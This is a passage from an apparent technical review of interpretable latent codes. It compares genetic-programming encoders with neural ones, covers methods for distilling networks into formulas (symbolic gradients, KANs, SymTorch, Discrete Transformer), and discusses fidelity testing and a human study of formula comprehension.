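These three Wellington studies computed the codes from all the rows and only then split the rows to train and test the classifier. They therefore don't show how well a formula works on rows that weren't used in the search, even though reuse on new data is one of the main reasons to want a formula. Uriot and colleagues tested this in 2022 by fitting each mapping to one part of the data and applying it to the rest. They then split the resulting codes, using one part to train a classifier and a decoder and the other to test them.

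The classifier was a random forest, scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each class. This prevents good results on a large class from hiding failures on small ones. The decoder was a neural network trained to rebuild the original inputs from the code.

The six objectives are those listed earlier with the formulas for the image segments. The distance objectives divide each squared error by the original distance, so stretching a distance from 1 to 2 incurs ten times the penalty of stretching one from 10 to 11. For each row and two others, the ranking objectives measure whether the nearer of the two stays nearer, with more weight on close neighbours.

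The table shows the balanced accuracy of each baseline, averaged over 30 runs, and the lowest and highest averages among the six evolved methods.

| Dataset (inputs, classes) | Dimensions | PCA | Locally linear embedding | Isomap | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (19, 7) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74–0.77 |
| | 3 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Ionosphere (34, 2) | 2 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77–0.79 |
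| | 3 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81–0.83 |
| German Credit (24, 2) | 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51–0.56 |
| | 3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Libras (90, 15) | 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.29–0.35 |
| | 3 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Telescope (10, 2) | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63–0.65 |
| | 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68–0.71 |

On Segmentation with two dimensions, every evolved method beat PCA, but none matched locally linear embedding. On Libras, the sign-language dataset, the evolved methods were only slightly better than PCA and far behind Isomap. Adding a third dimension closed most of the gap on Segmentation but not on Libras. On German Credit, no method exceeded 0.58 and guessing would give 0.5, so the results provide little evidence about any method.

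The evolved methods were also less consistent. On Segmentation with two dimensions, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.11 between runs, compared with 0.01 for PCA and locally linear embedding. A single run of the search could easily produce a code that is worse than PCA's.

The results for reconstruction error with two dimensions were different. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | PCA | Locally linear embedding | Isomap | Evolved: distances and rankings | Evolved: copy of a neural code | Evolved: autoencoder |
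|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Ionosphere | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.29–1.33 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| German Credit | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Libras | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Telescope | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Locally linear embedding had the best accuracy on Segmentation but the worst reconstruction error. Uriot and colleagues suggest this is because reconstruction gives every input equal weight, while a classifier may need only a few of them. The two evolved methods that aim at reconstruction, directly or through a neural network, did about as well as PCA on most datasets. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially on Ionosphere and Libras.

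Uriot and colleagues reasonably concluded that evolved mappings can compete with established methods, but their baselines did not include a neural autoencoder. They used neural networks to produce a target code for the trees and to measure reconstruction error, but did not report accuracy for a neural code. Their results therefore cannot show what a user loses by choosing formulas over a neural encoder.

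### A score for the complexity of a tree

Neither GP-MaL nor GP-MaL-MO encourages the search to keep individual trees small. Cravens and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with GP-EMaL (the E stands for "explainable"). It keeps GP-MaL-MO's first goal, a measure of neighbour order, but replaces the second, the number of trees, with a complexity score.

The score has an operator term and an asymmetry penalty for each operator in a tree. If L and R are the complexities of an operator's two branches, the operator term is L + R for addition and subtraction, the largest of L, R and L × R for multiplication and division, and 2^(L + R) for all other operators, such as the sigmoid and the maximum. The asymmetry penalty is 2^d − 1, where d is the difference between the branches' node counts, so it is zero when the branches are equally large.

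The following example uses three trees of the same shape and assumes that each leaf has a complexity of 1.

| Formula | Cost of the inner sum | Cost of the outer operator | Asymmetry penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depth + (width + fence) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2² − 1 = 3 | 8 |
| depth × (width + fence) | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 | 7 |
| max(depth, width + fence) | 2 | 2³ = 8 | 3 | 13 |

The outer operator has one node on its left and three on its right, which produces the penalty of 3. The inner sum is balanced and has no penalty.

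If a tree exceeds 75% of the maximum size, the program multiplies the tree's total by twice the ratio of its size to that maximum. This factor rises from about 1.5 to 2 at the maximum size. A code's complexity is the sum over all its trees, so extra dimensions still increase it.

Small choices in the score can change which formula counts as simpler. In the table, the product is scored as simpler than the plain sum of three lengths, but few readers would agree. If each leaf had a complexity of 2, the order would reverse, with 15 for the product and 13 for the sum. The asymmetry penalty can also differ between formulas that are mathematically the same. It is zero for (a + b) + (c + d), but 3 + 15 = 18 for ((a + b) + c) + d. The balanced version may be easier to read as a tree diagram, but both become a + b + c + d when written out.

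Users can change how much each operator adds to the complexity score. Cravens and colleagues point out that a physicist may find a sine or an exponential natural, while someone in finance may prefer sums and differences. This is sensible, but complexity scores from different settings are not comparable.

### Smaller trees and lower accuracy

Across seven datasets, GP-EMaL reduced the median number of nodes in the codes by a factor of about 100 compared with GP-MaL-MO, and accuracy hardly fell on most datasets. On one set of handwritten digits, a random forest reached about 97% accuracy using GP-EMaL codes with as few as 40 nodes in total, close to its accuracy with all 649 inputs. With GP-MaL-MO codes of 100 nodes, it reached about 93%.

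The loss of accuracy from using simpler codes was clearer on the hardest datasets. A typical GP-EMaL code for COIL20 had 20 trees of up to seven nodes and gave 94.2% accuracy. A typical GP-MaL-MO code had 29 trees of up to 31 nodes and gave 99.1%. The classifier made more than six times as many errors with the simpler code.

On Isolet, even GP-EMaL's most complex codes were about ten points less accurate than a random forest using all the inputs. GP-MaL-MO matched that baseline, but it needed about 1,000 nodes and 300 different inputs. No one could read such a code in a reasonable time, so neither method produced a short description that matched the baseline's accuracy on this dataset.

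Even the simpler COIL20 code is hard to understand. Each tree is short, but a reader has to work through 20 formulas, and understanding one does little to explain how it combines with the other 19. Each input is a single pixel, which has no meaning on its own. The complexity score adds up the trees as if they were separate, so it does not capture the effort of understanding them together. Cravens and colleagues measured nodes, operators and inputs, and left user testing for future work.

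### Evolved and neural encoders on the same data

Few studies compare evolved and neural encoders directly. Rodriguez-Coayahuitl, Morales-Reyes and Escalante (2018) described an early evolved autoencoder in *Towards Deep Representation Learning with Genetic Programming*. They estimated the search space for compressing images of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers, using trees that may each use every pixel and choose among four arithmetic operations. It contains at least 32 × 4⁴⁰⁹⁶ possibilities, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

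To make the search manageable, they divided the pixels into groups of four. Three trees compress each group into three numbers, and four more trees rebuild the pixels from those numbers. This limits each tree's inputs, much like the local connections in some neural networks, but one layer makes the code only a quarter smaller than the input. They compared the design with ordinary genetic programming, and only speculated that several stacked layers could compete with deep neural networks. Researchers have since found that evolving autoencoders is difficult even for small datasets that neural networks handle easily.

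The 2020 GP-MaL-MO experiments included a neural autoencoder. When results were averaged over different numbers of dimensions, the evolved codes beat the autoencoder on 10 of the 11 datasets with a random forest and on 9 with the nearest-neighbour classifier. The overall difference was not statistically significant with either classifier.

The autoencoder was also a weak baseline. Its only hidden layer was the latent code itself, so it could not build up intermediate results before compressing them. PCA also beat it on ten of the 11 datasets. A linear autoencoder with optimal weights is equivalent to PCA, so a neural one that does worse on almost every dataset may have been poorly trained or tuned. Lensen and colleagues wrote that they chose a simple design because more advanced autoencoders generally do worse than methods such as UMAP and are very hard to interpret. That may be true, but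 the experiments don't show how the evolved mappings compare with a good neural encoder.

A much larger comparison uses time series, such as heartbeats and sensor readings. *EvoTSC* (Yang, Xue and Zhang, 2026) evolves programs out of ready-made steps. A program can cut out part of a series, convert it to frequencies or to differences between successive readings, divide it into patches, and measure shapes or the spread of values in each patch. It then joins the results into one list of features for a classifier.

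The table shows the number of datasets, out of 86, on which EvoTSC was significantly better than, no different from, or significantly worse than five neural encoders. In the last column, all methods use the same type of classifier, an ensemble of randomised decision trees.

| Neural encoder | How it learned | Better / no difference / worse, with recommended classifiers | With the same classifier |
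|---|---|---|---|
| SoftCLT | on each dataset, without labels | 30 / 35 / 21 | 46 / 28 / 12 |
| TS2Vec | on each dataset, without labels | 39 / 22 / 25 | 45 / 32 / 9 |
| TiViT | on other data | 41 / 19 / 26 | 49 / 22 / 15 |
| MOMENT | on other data | 51 / 24 / 11 | 62 / 17 / 7 |
| Mantis | on other data | 53 / 22 / 11 | 52 / 18 / 16 |

EvoTSC won more often than it lost against each of the neural encoders, but it had the important advantage of using class labels while learning its features, which the encoders did not. Its search scored each program by how well a classifier could recognise the classes from the program's features. The shared classifier was also of the same type as the one in EvoTSC's search, which may explain part of the larger leads in the last column.

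Yang and colleagues' comparison with InceptionTime, a group of five neural networks trained with labels, is more even in this respect. A group of five EvoTSC models was significantly better than InceptionTime on 53 datasets and significantly worse on 23. This is good evidence that evolved features can compete with neural ones for classification, but it doesn't show how well either would preserve the structure of unlabelled data. EvoTSC's feature lists can also be long, and it makes its final decision with an ensemble of trees that is hard to follow.

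The individual steps of an evolved program are easier to check than those of a neural network. One branch of a program for heartbeats takes readings 103 to 123, converts them to frequencies, divides these into patches and looks for peaks in each patch. By the published definitions, 21 readings give 11 frequencies, and the patch length is a sixteenth of that, rounded down to zero. The software may enforce a minimum, but even a patch of one value could not contain a peak. Either the description is incomplete or the branch does nothing useful. A reader can find this problem with a few lines of arithmetic.

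A fair comparison would give both kinds of encoder the same rows, input scaling and number of latent dimensions. Either both or neither should use labels while learning the code. Both should have the same objective as far as possible, such as minimising the error in distances on the image segments. Both should be tuned with similar effort and tested on new rows with the same classifiers and decoders. Because evolved codes vary so much between runs, the results should include the spread as well as the best formula.

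The comparison should also vary the size of both encoders. Comparing two short formulas with a large network mixes the effect of using formulas with the effect of using few inputs. A better test would include neural encoders with gates that leave only three or six inputs open, and trees with several size limits. If a gated network were no more accurate than a formula with the same inputs, there would be little reason to prefer the network, since its arithmetic is harder to read. If it were much more accurate, the difference would directly measure the accuracy lost by using the short formula.

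## Experiments that turn a learned code into formulas

Researchers can also train a neural encoder first and then search for formulas that describe it. Gradient-based training finds a useful code, which gives the search a definite target for each latent dimension. Formulas that are accurate enough can explain the encoder or even replace it.

### Copying the values of a code

Uriot and colleagues did this in the plainest way. They trained an autoencoder, recorded its latent values for every row, and evolved one tree per dimension to minimise

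(1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ (lⱼ(xᵢ) − mⱼ(xᵢ))²,

where lⱼ(xᵢ) is the network's value for row i and dimension j, and mⱼ(xᵢ) is the tree's value. This is ordinary symbolic regression with the network's output as the correct answer. For the sign-language data, one run gave the two formulas x₀ − x₂₀x₈₆ + x₇ and x₁₆x₅₃ + x₂₉ + x₅₉.

Machine learning researchers call the original network the teacher and the simpler model that copies it the student. Uriot and colleagues warn that if the teacher performs badly, the student is bound to fail. If the teacher performs well, the student still learns to keep the information that the teacher's training favored. Of the two-dimensional evolved codes for German Credit, the one copied from the autoencoder gave the best reconstruction, but classification from it was hardly better than guessing. The autoencoder had learned to reconstruct the columns, which did not require it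 to keep the information that separates good borrowers from bad ones. The accuracy of the neural code itself is unknown, so some of that information may instead have been lost in the copying.

The student also copies whatever is arbitrary in the teacher. If a training run happens to produce the dimension 0.8 × width + 0.6 × depth, a perfect student returns exactly that formula, although another run might have rotated the axes differently. If the network stores width + depth after passing it through some nonlinear function with no standard name, the formula has to reproduce that function as well as the sum.

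### Matching directions instead of values

In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) assume that a neuron computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is a concept with a short formula and φ is an unknown invertible function of one variable. Because φ is invertible, f and g carry the same information, but φ can distort the values of g so that they look very different from those of f. Their method removes this distortion from the problem.

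Their gradients are more alike. The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in the direction of steepest increase. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x).

At any point, φ′(g(x)) is a single number. If φ is increasing, this number can change the arrow's length but not its direction, so dividing each arrow by its length removes the effect of φ.

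Suppose a neuron computes the cube of x₁² + x₂². The table compares it with two candidate formulas at the point (3, 4).

| Function | Value | Gradient | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron: (x₁² + x₂²)³ | 15,625 | (11,250, 15,000) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| x₁² + x₂² | 25 | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| x₁² + 2x₂² | 41 | (6, 16) | (0.35, 0.94) |

Both candidates match the neuron's values very poorly, but the first matches its gradient direction exactly and the second does not. Comparing directions at a single point is not enough, because 3x₁ + 4x₂ also has the normalised gradient (0.6, 0.8). But that formula has the same gradient direction everywhere, whereas the neuron's direction at (4, 3) is (0.8, 0.6).

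Patel and Wetzel train a network, calculate the normalised gradient of a chosen neuron for every row of data, and then evolve formula trees with PySR-style genetic search. Each tree's score is the average squared distance between its normalised gradients and the neuron's. If the neuron computed the cube of x₁² + x₂², then at (3, 4) x₁² + 2x₂² would score 0.08 and x₁² + x₂² would score zero, because cubing doesn't change the normalised gradient. The search can therefore return x₁² + x₂², which takes seven nodes using only addition and multiplication, instead of its cube, which takes 23.

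If φ is decreasing, all the normalised gradients reverse and the search returns the concept with a minus sign. The method also loses the concept's scale and any added constant. To recover the neuron's values, one can plot them against g and fit a curve in one variable, which is much easier. The method is useless for a neuron with only one input, since every normalised gradient is then 1 or −1.

Wetzel also argues for the converse, that two functions with the same normalised gradients everywhere must contain the same information. This requires the points that share a value of g to form one connected piece. In a U-shaped region, a neuron could equal the height in the left arm and a stretched version of the height in the right arm. Its normalised gradients would point straight up everywhere, but no single φ would convert height into the neuron's value. Patel and Wetzel mention that a search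 could return a formula that is correct only piece by piece in this way, but they did not see it happen.

### Matrices and conserved quantities

They tested the method on 12 quantities that stay constant while other things change. None of the networks received the quantity as a target. Instead, each was a Siamese network, which applies the same encoder to several inputs and learns which of them belong together. A training example consisted of an anchor A, a positive P that shared the quantity with it, and a negative N that did not. With d as the squared distance between two outputs, the loss was

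max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

which is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin α.

In the matrix tests, the anchor was a matrix A and the positive was MAM⁻¹, where M was a random invertible matrix. This operation changes the entries of A but preserves its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) and its determinant. The networks tended to learn the trace. To make them learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel used only matrices with equal traces, so the trace could not distinguish the positive from the negative. For the physical systems, the anchor and the positive were two measurements from one trajectory, and the negative came from another.

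| Quantity | Known formula | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of a 2 × 2 matrix | A₁₁ + A₂₂ | (A₁₁ + A₂₂)/(−0.878) |
| Determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Energy in a quartic potential | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Energy in an exponential potential | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| Spacetime interval | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

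The constants are close, and the signs and overall factors don't matter. Doubling exp(x + 1), for example, gives exp(x + 1.693). Patel and Wetzel report a correct formula in all 12 tests.

Each search returned a list of formulas of increasing length, and the published one is whichever came closest to the known answer. The right formula was often the one at which the error dropped most steeply, but a scientist who did not know the answer would have only that rule of thumb. Some networks at first learned a polynomial approximation to the quantity, and Patel and Wetzel had to sample the data from a wider range to correct this. In the quartic case, the search also returned a formula with exp(x²), which agrees with 1 + x² + ½x⁴ up to the fourth power of x. Without the constant 1, the two expressions equal 0.284 and 0.281 at x = 0.5, but 53.6 and 12 at x = 2, so the wrong formula would have been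 hard to reject on a narrow range of data.

### Reading a classifier

In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) had developed the method for networks that sort data into two classes. Wetzel tested it on six artificial datasets, in each of which a known formula determined the class. For each dataset, Wetzel trained a network with two layers of 1,000 neurons, removed the final sigmoid, and searched for a formula whose gradients matched the network's. For comparison, Wetzel also used the same search program to look for a classifying formula directly in the data.

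The direct search found three of the six expressions and nothing meaningful for the others. The gradient method found suitable solutions for all six, which Wetzel counts as four exact forms and two good approximations. Wetzel suggests several reasons for the difference. The direct search learns only from rows on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, while the gradient method uses a gradient from every row. The direct search must also use nodes to represent the threshold. In the gradient method, the network smooths out noise before the formula search begins.

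For x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂², the search returned the approximation −0.712x₁ + x₂. Wetzel rescales and squares this to obtain x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², but squaring the printed formula gives −2.81x₁x₂, so there is probably a misprint. If the sign is plus, the result makes sense for positive inputs, because the true normalised gradient stays between (0.55, 0.83) and (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the linear formula has the constant direction (0.58, 0.81). The formula would be a poor description where the inputs have opposite signs.

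In the other case, the true rule was p/q > 1, where p = x₁x₂ and q = (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)². The search returned p − q. Because q is positive, p/q > 1 and p − q > 0 are the same condition, so the labels alone do not determine which quantity the network should compute. Wetzel describes the result as a failure to learn the division, but the formula may accurately describe what the network learned.

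### Concepts spread over several neurons

Wetzel states that the method cannot capture information distributed among several neurons. For example, a network could store an angle θ as two latent dimensions, sin θ and cos θ. Together they determine the angle, but neither is an invertible function of it. The gradient of sin θ points the same way as the gradient of θ where cos θ is positive and the opposite way where cos θ is negative, so if the data cover a full circle, the formula θ would fail on half of them. The search could still find sin θ, but that formula would describe only one of the two neurons.

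Considering the neurons jointly doesn't help much. If a concept g depends on neurons f₁ to fₖ, its gradient must be a weighted sum of their gradients, with weights that can vary from point to point. With one neuron, this fixes the direction of g's gradient up to reversal, but with two, the gradient can lie anywhere in a plane. Once there are as many neurons as inputs, and their gradients are independent, any formula satisfies the condition. Patel and Wetzel avoided the problem by giving their networks a single latent neuron.

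### Formulas for X-ray spectra

In *Extracting latent representations from X-ray spectra*, Pinciroli Vago and colleagues compressed spectra from the Chandra space telescope, each resampled at 400 energies, into an eight-dimensional code, using an autoencoder trained on more than 17,000 of them. They then ran PySR on about 3,200 further spectra from sources of known type to find formulas relating each latent dimension to the source's brightness in soft, medium, hard and broad energy bands. The formulas could use four arithmetic operations and the logarithm, with at most seven nodes, and the researchers then simplified them by hand.

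For active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of some galaxies, the first latent dimension correlated strongly with hard/broad, the share of the brightness at high energies. Other correlations were weaker, at about 0.57 between the fifth dimension and medium/hard, and about 0.69 between the eighth and (soft − hard)/broad. Squaring these correlations gives the share of each dimension's variation that a linear relation with its formula accounts for, which is about a third for the fifth and just under half for the eighth.

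For young stars, the fifth dimension had a different formula, hard/(broad + soft). The encoder applies the same function to every object, so these formulas describe how its output varies with brightness within one type of source. They do not describe the encoder itself, whose inputs are the 400 points of the spectrum, not the band measurements. An astronomer can still use them to infer what a high value is likely to mean.

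A linear model that used all eight dimensions together did better, explaining 83% of the variation in a standard hardness ratio across the labelled sources. The comparison is rough because the quantity is different and the sample is broader, but it suggests that the code contains much of the physics without giving each quantity its own dimension.

### Distilling one part of a network

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) use the term "symbolic distillation" for translating network components into formulas. Their software records a chosen component's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on the pairs, and can replace the component with the resulting formula. The rest of the network can then continue training.

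Their most convincing results come from networks designed so that each component does one job. To model particles that attract or repel each other, they used a graph neural network, in which one small network computes a message for each pair of particles and another turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration. Fitting a formula to the first network recovered the correct force law in all four systems they tried, including a spring and an inverse-square repulsion. PySR failed when they applied it directly to the data. A direct search has to find both functions at once. If each function had 1,000 candidates, there would be a million combinations to search, compared with 2,000 candidates in total for separate searches.

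Without such a design, a network may split one function among several components, so the formula for any one component describes only part of the function. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted planetary motion accurately. Formulas fitted to its predictions gave different force laws for different samples, and none matched Newton's law of gravitation.

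Formulas distilled from a network can occasionally predict better than the network itself. Tan and colleagues embedded the three variables of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, in high-dimensional data. They trained a linear encoder, a linear decoder, and, between them, a small network that predicts how the latent code changes. The formulas they distilled from this network differed from the Lorenz equations, partly because the encoder had learned different axes. The neural version predicted best on the one trajectory used for training, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new trajectories. Apparently, the network had fitted peculiarities of its training trajectory that a short formula could not reproduce.

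### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Some researchers design the network so that conversion is easier from the start. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) in 2024. An ordinary network puts a number on each connection and a fixed curve in each unit. A KAN puts a learnable curve on each connection, and the units just add:

xⱼ(next layer) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ).

Sums and one-variable curves can express a product, such as the area of a garden plot. The first layer computes u = width + depth and v = width − depth. The second applies the curves u²/4 and −v²/4 and adds the results. For a plot of 10 by 20, this gives 225 − 25 = 200.

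After training, the user can plot each curve and replace it with the closest familiar function, such as a sine or a square, stretched and shifted to fit. This works well only if the curves resemble familiar functions, and Bagrow and Bongard (2025) found in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that they often do not. One reason is that many sets of curves give the same output. A KAN with multiplication can build sin(x)/x from the factors sin(x) and 1/x, but it can also multiply the first factor by any nonzero function and divide the second by the same function.

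Bagrow and Bongard define symbolic fidelity as the share of active connections whose curves a short expression can reproduce within a set tolerance. They also propose S2KAN, a variant that gives each connection a set of familiar functions during training and uses gates to turn off unneeded functions. The table shows medians over 30 fits. In the fidelity columns, a curve counts as reproduced only if a single stretched and shifted function accounts for at least 99.99% of its variance.

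| Dataset | Fidelity, KAN | Fidelity, S2KAN | Test R², KAN | Test R², S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 10.5% | 22.4% | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Concrete strength | 0% | 77.8% | 0.915 | 0.894 |
| Power plant output | 0% | 35.5% | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor temperature | 0% | 19.4% | 0.696 | 0.682 |

The results depend heavily on the tolerance. The ordinary KANs reach between 34% and 83% if each curve may be represented by a sum of up to three functions that explains 99% of the variance. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that the measure can also favour S2KAN when the functions it can choose from overlap with those used for scoring. Readable curves also do not guarantee a readable model. The S2KAN for concrete still had 61 active curves, though this was far fewer than the ordinary KAN's 448.

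Small errors in the curves can add up in the complete formula. *Can KAN CANs?* (2025) applied a special type of KAN to the elasticity of materials and reported that in a few cases the extracted formulas predicted worse than the network they came from. KANs also have not spread far beyond small scientific problems. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) found that KAN layers performed about as well as ordinary ones, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

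Newer methods make the conversion step smaller. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) builds networks from units that change smoothly between exponentials, sine waves, powers and logarithms during training. The network is a formula throughout, and a final step rewrites it in short elementary expressions. The method recovered most of the formulas behind artificial datasets and was up to 100 times faster than the strongest search method on large datasets. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) uses a trained network's derivatives to detect when a function separates into simpler parts, then finds a formula for each part. For example, if the effect of width never depends on depth, the function must be the sum of one part that depends only on width and another that depends only on depth.

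### Programs from a Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, applied the same idea to programs. In an ordinary transformer, each internal number can contribute to many overlapping features. Their Discrete Transformer keeps separate variables in a list that it can only add to. Its attention heads can only copy a value from one position in the sequence to another, and its small arithmetic networks usually take two variables each. At the start of training, each choice of variable or position is a blend of the options. Lowering a temperature setting from 10 to 0.1 gradually turns each blend into a single choice.

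To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head always looks back a fixed number of places or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. PySR finds a formula for each arithmetic network. They then start from the output and substitute these descriptions backwards until only the original inputs remain. For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the raw program contained constants such as −0.41 and 3.57, but it simplified to

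y = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Two more reached 98% and 99%. The program for division by three was right 67% of the time, and the one for motion in a magnetic field only 2%. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, was perfect on 21 of the same tasks but cannot handle decimals. The Discrete Transformer also gave accurate programs for five tasks that need decimals. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks those operators can express.

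The network's design also affects which program the method produces. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic networks, the model found the larger of two numbers by copying it instead of calculating it. For a simulated spring, hiding the two most recent outputs changed the rule from yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ to the equivalent yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Each program correctly describes its own network. But the method works only on networks designed to be converted into code, so it cannot convert an existing transformer.

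### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued against this approach for important decisions. If an explanation matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation offered alongside it must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person affected by the decision cannot tell which group they are in. The explanation may also rely on different inputs than the model does. Rudin advised training an interpretable model from the start, which often sacrifices little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful. For latent codes, that would mean evolving the formulas directly.

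A seventh experiment by Wetzel shows that a formula can agree very closely with a network's output and still be the wrong explanation of the network, because it uses different inputs. The products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other, so either product was enough to classify every row. The direct formula search used x₁x₂ alone, while the gradient method showed that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting the network.

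Scientists who distil networks into formulas can reasonably reply that they do not intend to keep the black box. In the particle experiments, the network made the search for a force law manageable, and scientists can then judge the law by how well it agrees with observations. The result is the kind of interpretable model Rudin recommends, although the scientists did not start with one. Searching directly for a formula failed in those experiments and on half of Wetzel's classification problems, so starting with an interpretable model is not always practical.

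Rudin's dilemma also allows exact explanations. A network with a million weights can compute a simple function, and a formula that matches the network on every input is then correct and much shorter. Making the network unnecessary is not a defect in such a formula.

A weaker reply applies to networks that people will keep using. Tan and colleagues argue that formulas are among the few ways to understand what a complex component does, and that it would otherwise remain opaque. That may justify an approximate formula as a research tool. But it doesn't answer Rudin's point about the 10%, which still seems right for medical or legal decisions, because people need to know the formula's errors before they rely on it.

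### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is agreement with the network, so the test must compare the formula with the network's output and not with the true answer. It should use rows that played no part in the search and treat each latent dimension separately. A convenient measure is

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between formula and network)/(variance of the network's output).

A correlation is a weaker test, because it ignores errors of scale and offset. For a formula from the gradient method, one should fit the curve φ on some rows and calculate R² on others. An average can hide a group of rows where the formula fails, so one should also report the largest errors and the rows that produce them.

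A formula can match an encoder on ordinary data and still use the wrong inputs. Suppose an encoder computes width + 0.1 × depth, and every plot is twice as deep as it is wide. The formula 1.2 × width then has an R² of 1. But if only the depth rises by 10 metres, the encoder's output rises by 1 and the formula's does not change. Comparing gradients, or changing one input at a time and running both models, exposes the error. These tests can include plots that nobody has measured, because the encoder can compute outputs for them too.

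When no short formula is accurate everywhere, a local one may still be useful. Tan and colleagues tested SLIME, which fits a formula to a network's behaviour around one example, using real neighbours and artificial points. They compared it with LIME, which fits a weighted sum, at five points in each of eight datasets. SLIME was consistently more faithful to the network on new points from the same neighbourhoods. The comparison did not measure fidelity outside those neighbourhoods.

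The most demanding test is to put the formula into the network and measure the effect on the final output. Tan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They compressed the inputs of one layer to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight, then replaced the layer with formulas. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.44. This increase is hard to interpret without a control, because they had chosen the layer whose replacement did the least harm, and a network can sometimes work without a layer. They therefore also tried skipping the layers, and the formulas did better, especially when they replaced several layers at once.

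The swap has to be tested before any further training. Once the rest of the network has adapted to the formula, good performance shows that the combination works, not that the formula matches the part it replaced. Similarly, the Lorenz formulas predicted new trajectories much better than the network did, so their predictions must have differed from the network's.

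## Experiments with people

A formula can match an encoder perfectly and still be useless to someone who cannot understand it, so some researchers have tested how well people understand formulas and latent codes. They used different tasks for the two, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Copying formulas from memory

For *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) recruited 20 graduate students and graduate degree holders in fields such as physics, biology and accounting. Each participant looked at a mathematical expression for ten seconds, wrote it down from memory with a tablet pen, and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). After five practice expressions, they did this for 25 more in random order. The expressions used the letters t, u, x, y and z, numbers, the four arithmetic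 operations, powers, roots, logarithms and exponentials.

The median difficulty was 0.3 or less for all nine expressions of up to size 7, and at least 16 of the 20 participants copied each of them correctly. For sizes 8 to 10, between 6 and 13 participants succeeded. For sizes 16 and above, no more than two did. (A square counts as one operator here, so x² has size 2.)

| Expression | Size | Median difficulty | Correct copies out of 20 |
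|---|---|---|---|
| exp(√(log(t²))) | 5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 0.375 | 12 |
| z/x + (x/y)/(t/u) | 11 | 0.625 | 7 |
| (t × x)/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.625 | 2 |
| t × x + u × y + z × y + x × u + t × z | 19 | 0.637 | 2 |

Size alone accounted for 79% of the variation in the ratings, but the three expressions of size 11 show that other features matter too. Someone can remember the first as four logarithms, two added and two subtracted, but the other two have no such pattern. Icke and Rosenberg therefore fitted a formula that also uses the depth of the tree and the number and average size of its distinguishable parts, or blocks. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.96. Length and nesting made expressions harder, while division into compact blocks made them easier. The formula's exact weights are uncertain because they come from only 25 expressions.

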